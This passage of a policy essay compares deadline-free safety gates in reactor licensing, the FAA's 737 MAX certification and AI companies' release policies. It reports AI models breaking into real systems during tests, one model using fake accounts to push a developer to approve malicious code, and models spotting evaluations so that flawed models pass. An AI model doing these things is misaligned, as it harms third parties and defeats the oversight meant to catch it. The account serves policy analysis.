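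In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress established. The committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This focus is a reasonable use of scarce experts if someone can tell in advance which issues will matter.

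The NRC's new Part 53, written with advanced reactors in mind, repeats the rule that a combined licence holder may not operate until the plant meets its criteria. But the NRC can weaken the evidence that a criterion has been met without changing that rule. An overhaul it proposed in September 2026 includes looser, graded requirements for quality assurance, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. At Vogtle, the NRC relied on the company's quality system for most of what its own inspectors did not see. The White House order also asks for strict limits on when the agency may demand design changes after construction has begun. Those limits would protect builders from expensive changes but make it harder to fix problems discovered late.

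### The former commissioners

Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve object most to a single time limit for every design, which they call "arbitrary" because it applies even if a reactor raises safety questions that nobody has evaluated. They also fear that a regulator seen to put the schedule first will lose public confidence, and that foreign buyers will stop treating an American licence as a mark of quality. In *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, a letter to Congress, Burns and Ostendorff (2025) support a more efficient NRC but warn that a single serious accident could derail the nuclear expansion, as Three Mile Island did. They point out that the White House wanted faster reviews and a smaller staff at the same time, and that the president had removed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

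Some former commissioners support the changes. Nine of them urged Congress to drop the hearing that the NRC must hold on a new reactor even if nobody objects, which would save three to six months, according to Nuclear News' *Former NRC commissioners lend support to efforts to eliminate mandatory hearings* (2025). Jeffrey Merrifield, a former commissioner and now a lawyer at Pillsbury, defended the order in E&E News' *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*, arguing that the agency still makes the final decision on safety.

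The 2026 permits don't settle the argument, because they allow construction only. Each company needs a separate operating licence, with its own 18-month review limit, before it can load fuel. The Tennessee Valley Authority has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will bear the cost. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to go ahead and expects to start the plant early in the next decade if it does, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Any mistakes from a hurried review in 2026 may therefore not come to light until the 2030s.

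## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline can't carry passengers in a new model of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. As with reactor licensing, there is no fixed deadline. This system, which the AI company Anthropic has urged as a model for regulating AI, has helped make flying very safe. But the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 under its normal procedures, and by March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

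### How a design earns its certificate

A manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the aircraft's design. The company and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. These are normally the rules in force on the application date, plus special conditions for any feature the rules do not cover. The company then shows that the design complies with each rule by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

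Certification checks can be very specific. The 737 MAX 10's last certification flight, in 2026, tested whether people on board could hear the lavatory smoke detector and the cabin speakers, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). That completed the flight tests, but the plane could not yet be certified because Boeing had finished only 32% of the system safety assessments, which examine what happens when equipment fails.

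The FAA has no deadline for its decision, and an application is never approved just because time has passed. An application for a large airliner lasts five years, after which the company must meet a more recent set of rules, so delay can make approval harder to get.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees serve as "authorized representatives" and judge on the FAA's behalf whether their colleagues' work complies with the rules. The FAA decides which items it will examine itself. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency would need many more engineers to do without them. An international panel of regulators that studied the MAX concluded that delegation is not unsafe in itself if the FAA stays properly involved, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

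But Boeing pays these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report also documents four cases in which representatives kept important information from the FAA, though not all of them broke a rule. In one, Boeing discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA.

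### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft. In the spring of 2011 American Airlines, for years an exclusive Boeing customer, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

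It also let Boeing apply for an amended type certificate, with the 737 MAX treated as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The changed parts of such an aircraft must meet current rules, but the FAA can grant exceptions, for instance where compliance would be impractical.

Boeing's senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called it an "excitement generator" and told investigators that it counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. It did not count down to the FAA's decision, which had no date. The agency's review doesn't look hurried, since it took about five years from Boeing's application in January 2012. The schedule had more effect on what Boeing chose to build and what it told the reviewers.

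The most expensive constraint was on pilot training. Airlines save money if crews who fly the previous 737 can switch to the new one after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told investigators that avoiding the simulator was a "design objective".

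### How MCAS got through

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. The aircraft has two sensors that measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

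| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | Boeing gives the FAA a list of 201 significant changes from the previous 737, which mentions MCAS briefly |
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system |
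| December 2015 | An authorized representative asks whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS |
| March 2016 | Boeing increases MCAS's power to move the stabilizer at low speed |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the first MAX model |

Notes from the June 2013 meeting show that Boeing employees described MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim to avoid extra scrutiny, not because they thought this was clearer. According to the notes, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing has since said that the team decided to keep using the name MCAS, and the House committee accepts that MCAS was technically an extension of Speed Trim. Boeing also gave the FAA some documents that described it as new.

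FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing was not required to share the result of the simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

The 2016 redesign of MCAS mattered most. Boeing gave the system more power so that the aircraft's handling near a stall would meet an FAA requirement, but it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

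FAA staff involved in flight testing had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification had not, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that Boeing never submitted certification documents showing how much further the software could now lower the nose. Both accounts summarise a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2020). FAA officials had meanwhile concentrated on the larger engines and the landing gear, which they considered riskier, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

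In a second report in February 2021, DOT OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The international panel thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have opened a formal inquiry into the software, and would then probably have noticed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgment after the crashes, so it may have overestimated how easily the engineers would have noticed the problem.

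On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The FAA had let the MAX keep flying between the two accidents while Boeing worked on a software change. Once the aircraft was certified, uncertainty no longer kept it on the ground, and the FAA needed a reason to stop it from flying.

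### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Early forecasts were that a simple software change would soon return it to service. In November 2019, FAA administrator Steve Dickson told his staff to take whatever time they needed. The next month he told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable was unrealistic.

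The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Before airlines could carry passengers in the MAX again, they and Boeing had to meet several conditions:

- The new MCAS software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.
- The alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree works on every aircraft. This is the alert that Boeing had known since 2017 to be faulty.
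- Mechanics separate wiring that ran too close together, a problem that engineers found during the grounding.
- Pilots learn revised emergency procedures and train in a simulator.
- Each aircraft passes a sensor test and makes a flight without passengers.

By January 2020, halfway through the grounding, Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest for simulator training. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total.

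The FAA had no statutory deadline in either review, so the lack of one can't explain why the second was more thorough. By 2019 the agency knew which system had failed, foreign regulators were checking its work, and nobody could present MCAS as a minor addition. Boeing couldn't make the FAA hurry, but the Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that the company had still inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

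### The 2022 deadline for cockpit alerts

Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 is the only current Boeing airliner without one. Installing it on the MAX would have threatened the programme's cost, schedule and training goals, according to a Boeing presentation from June 2012. The presentation recommended asking the finance staff "how to structure our cost story" for the FAA. The agency granted an exception because it judged the system impractical. Some experts think the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

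In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA two years to finish certifying designs with older alerting systems. After 27 December 2022, any newly certified airliner design would need a modern one. Boeing's smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still under review in late 2022.

Congress had meant the date to force a safety improvement. As the date approached, the FAA could rush its review, Boeing could redesign the cockpits of two models, which would then no longer match the rest of the family, or Congress could change the law. Boeing lobbied to change the law, and its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the people killed in the crashes opposed an exemption.

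That December, Congress narrowed the ban to designs whose makers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). In exchange, every MAX must get a system that estimates the aircraft's angle of attack from other instruments, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings. The manufacturer must pay for these changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

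The compromise had some merit, because the original deadline would not have changed the MAX aircraft already in service. But Congress tied the new dates to the MAX 10's approval. Although Boeing had little reason to stall, with customers waiting for the aircraft, each month's delay to that model also postponed the safety improvements for the rest of the fleet.

The original deadline worked like the "hammer" provisions that Congress has used on slow agencies, except that it would have penalized the applicant. It failed because Boeing could reasonably expect Congress to withdraw it. The FAA did not rush either approval to meet the deadline. In November 2023, when Boeing expected the MAX 10 to be certified in 2024, the agency said that "safety will dictate the certification timeline", according to FLYING's *Boeing 737 Max 10 Clears Significant FAA Hurdle*.

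Because the FAA did not certify the MAX 7 by the 2022 deadline, it avoided approving the MAX's flawed engine anti-ice system for that model. In 2023 it emerged that the system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7 but withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

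### Approval in 2026

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring a redesigned anti-ice system, better cockpit alerts and new flight-control software. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots interact with the aircraft. Boeing also blamed the pandemic and the move to new certification procedures for the delay, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

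The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. It was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New MAX aircraft must therefore have the added alerting features from October 2027, and existing ones by October 2029.

Boeing had finished less than a third of the MAX 10's safety assessments by July, about three months before approval. The remaining work may have been rushed, or many assessments may have been nearly complete and awaiting final documents. The percentage finished isn't enough to tell which.

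The FAA has also returned some of the powers it took from Boeing. It stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates on alternate weeks for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and fully returned the task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

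Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the same factories were producing the same aircraft under both arrangements. But it tested only whether Boeing's staff could judge finished aircraft against an approved design, not whether they would report doubts about the design itself, which was the failure in the MCAS case.

### Making a change look small

A drug company can gain more time by submitting a late analysis, and merging companies can do so by withdrawing their notification and filing again. Boeing had no official deadline to extend, so it had more to gain from influencing which conditions applied and how closely the FAA examined them. Presenting MCAS as part of an older system reduced the scrutiny it received, and the exception for cockpit alerts removed a condition altogether.

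Experts disagree about how much the amended certificate mattered. The Special Committee on the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the Transportation Secretary appointed, asked a wide range of people whether applying for a new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required more modern safety features. The international panel took a middle position. It thought the rules for modified aircraft worked well for individual changes but did not adequately address how those changes combined.

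In July 2012, the FAA classified the MAX as a significant change from the previous model. MCAS got less attention because it was one small entry among 201 changes, and nothing required the FAA to review it again when Boeing made it more powerful in 2016. A gate can prevent this if any important redesign automatically reopens review of the items it affects, and if the reviewer, rather than the applicant, decides which redesigns are important.

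The 2020 act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. Disclosure depends on the company recognising what is critical. Teal approved the 2016 redesign, but told investigators he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it.

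## AI companies' own conditions for release

Boeing employees judged much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA wrote the rules and could refuse the certificate. A frontier AI company writes the conditions its own models must meet before release, runs most of the tests and decides whether the models have passed.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted a framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December. Both frameworks are condition-based gates. If a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before it develops the model further. The gates have no set dates, though Anthropic recently added a 14-day internal wait. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks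 have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The company worries that models able to speed up AI development would very quickly bring on every other danger, such as help with biological weapons.

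Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees AI progress double in speed, or expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if developers ordinarily triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

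No single test can show whether this has happened. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began writing a case for each model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that by August 2026 models scored so high on Anthropic's best research tests that the tests could no longer measure how much the models were improving.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the prospectus concerns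 the company's whole research effort and the safety report concerns a single model. Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, but a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than the volume of a reactor's cooling tank.

The policy has two lists of safeguards for this threshold. Under the list Anthropic recommends to the whole industry, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed hackers and its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard unilaterally.

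The other list contains Anthropic's own plans. The company will fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also planned to become better at defeating its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try, and it met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. These measures are useful, but none requires the company to hold back a model.

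The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The company needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway.

### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

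OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. It must secure a High model before release and a Critical model during development, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI uses automated tests and closer expert study to judge whether a model qualifies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and management decides.

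OpenAI applied the framework to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal test results and advice from experts. OpenAI applied the threshold cautiously by not waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous.

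In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what protections a Critical model would need, and had said it would halt further development until it did. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also tightened controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

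OpenAI was therefore rewriting its rules when it already had a model that might be Critical. In mid-November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as its flagship. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported that both this model and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders, but AISI considered the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The rating did not keep the models off the market, because OpenAI could release them once it judged its own safeguards sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

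### How the conditions moved

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. The company has revised the policy eight times since.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Written cases replace tests fixed in advance, and the interval between full assessments grows from three months to six |
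| May 2025 | The security standard for the next level of models no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry and drops the general promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Anthropic states that it may still pause when the policy does not require it |
| July 2026 | If the overall pace of AI progress is steady or slowing, the research threshold is not met, however much AI is helping |

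Several of these changes have good explanations. In May 2025 Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, which did not depend on an employee stealing the model. But it made the change only eight days before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. It said the July 2026 change was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved "difficult to operationalize", but it made that change a week before 15 July, the date of the models assessed in its next risk report. An AI company can amend its own rule when it is inconvenient, whereas Boeing had to ask the FAA for an exception to a rule on cockpit alerts.

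The current policy still commits Anthropic to delaying models that pass the research threshold if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic makes no firm commitment for cases where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, though it would "strongly consider" pausing. A pause would hurt the company most in that situation, which is probably also the most likely one.

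Anthropic justified the change by saying that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped, and added that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

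Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the 2026 rewrite among his criticisms of Anthropic because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He pointed to decisions that had cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agrees that these decisions were real sacrifices.

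In April 2025, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to do so only after confirming that the risk had really changed and concluding that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

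The argument for this clause is that withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers prevents less harm if criminals can already get it from a rival's model. That is true, but a second model with weak safeguards still gives criminals another option if the first company tightens its own. The standard can also fall a little with every release if each developer promises only to do better than the most careless one. The FDA doesn't relax its evidence rules for one drug company because another has sold something unsafe, but it has authority over both companies, and no AI company has authority over its competitors.

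Both companies have nevertheless held work back. Besides OpenAI's pause in August, Anthropic paused some training after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned staff had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to their old roles. On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). These pauses support Amodei's claim that flexibility has not meant recklessness, but the companies themselves decide when they start and end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

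### Days and weeks to test

AI companies have often set a launch date before testing was finished, although a gate with no deadline should give testers as much time as they need. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's testers now had only days, after getting six months with GPT-4 in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. The accounts came largely from unnamed people, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

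Anthropic's 2023 policy required full tests every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says the extra days produced better tests, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, but no outside reviewer had to agree to the extension.

Outside testers have had more time in 2026 than in 2025, but not always before the key decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week window. That is long compared with a few days, but it is still a snapshot, because the companies were updating their models throughout the year.

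METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's 186-page risk report, but only after Anthropic had published it on 14 August 2026. METR's review of the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, came out 67 days after the report. Its review of the section on automated research came out after 83 days, on 5 November. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days when a formal review is required, so both reviews would have missed that target. Four days after the second review, Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos 5.2. Unless a government requests limits, as one did for GPT-5.6's first release, a company can release a model without waiting for outside reviewers to finish.

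### What outsiders could check

The October review is the most informative test so far of whether an outsider can verify a company's conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable goals. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

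Limited capability stops being enough to justify release as models improve. Under Anthropic's policy, the case for release may rest heavily on limited capability while the risk is merely plausible, but it needs other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Models that can do a day's skilled work unaided are close to needing that evidence, if they don't already.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

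METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a fair concern, because details of how a company automates research could speed up its rivals, which is the danger the threshold is meant to address. The redactions also mean that the public must take METR's word for its conclusions, much as METR took Anthropic's word in the earlier review.

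METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the July models, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding that this risk was very low. METR did not find in either year-end review that Anthropic had understated the overall danger, but it repeatedly objected that the company's evidence was too weak for its conclusions.

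Outside scrutiny has also led Anthropic to a case it had missed. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. While gathering records to share with METR in August, it found a fourth case in a set of records its search had overlooked. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

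### When a model recognises the test

Release conditions depend on tests, which predict real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

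The 96% does not mean that the model misbehaved elsewhere, or that it changed its behaviour because it suspected a test. A model that suspected it was being tested even in ordinary use might behave well all the time. The problem arises when a model can tell tests from ordinary use, which a test alone can't rule out.

Suppose a company builds 100 models, of which 10 would do something dangerous in real use. A good test catches 9 of the 10, so 91 models pass and about 1% of those are dangerous. Now suppose most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 2. Then 98 models pass and about 8% of those are dangerous, which is barely below the original 10%. The same models would score better in the second case.

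In a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop is a large improvement if it reflects better training. But Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

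Anthropic and AISI have disagreed over a similar comparison. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two organisations differ on whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. Either cause could produce the better scores, so the scores alone can't settle the disagreement.

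More time does not solve this, because an extra month of the same tests would only measure more precisely how a model behaves when it suspects a test. A failed test is still informative, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test would probably also misbehave when it doesn't. The problem affects tests of ability less than tests of conduct, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could hide one it has. More realistic tests help, but only until models learn to recognise them too.

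Records of ordinary work are better evidence than test results, but a company can collect them only after it has put a model to use, even if only among its own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes. The company's scaling policy cites the same problem as a reason for not guaranteeing that it will always meet its recommended standard on misalignment, since models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

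## The US government's 30-day window for frontier AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI decide when their models are ready for release, but since June 2026 the US government has asked to examine the most capable ones first. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process through which companies can give officials up to 30 days of early access. The end of that period has no legal effect. That summer the government nevertheless restricted models from both companies, without publishing a time limit.

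### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could look for flaws in their software before criminals did. The White House then drafted an order to give the government early access to such models too. The draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed up to 90 days of early access. Some in the industry reportedly asked for 14 days.

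Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the draft but conceded that participating companies would release their models later than companies that did not take part. They also questioned whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had the resources for the work. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, CAISI would be testing about six models at a time with 90-day reviews, or about two with 30-day reviews.

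The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned him that morning to warn that voluntary review could become licensing. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured signing, and the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

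Twelve days later Trump signed an order that repeats the draft almost word for word, but with 30 days instead of 90. The order gives no reason for the number, which looks more like a compromise between the two camps than an estimate of how long the tests take.

### What the order covers

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies the window to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which agencies measure with classified benchmarks. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order, although Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about models that could help make biological weapons.

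Under the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If a company plans to give its partners a new model on 1 October and release it to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order sets no minimum length for the partners' stage, so the company could also release the model to partners and the public on the same day.

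"Up to 30 days" only caps the early access that the framework provides for. It is neither a ceiling clock nor a floor clock, because officials have no decision to finish by day 30 and the company doesn't have to wait until then.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company can't sue for a faster review as a solar farm developer can. But the statement about licensing covers only that section. The order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

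### Anthropic's models go offline

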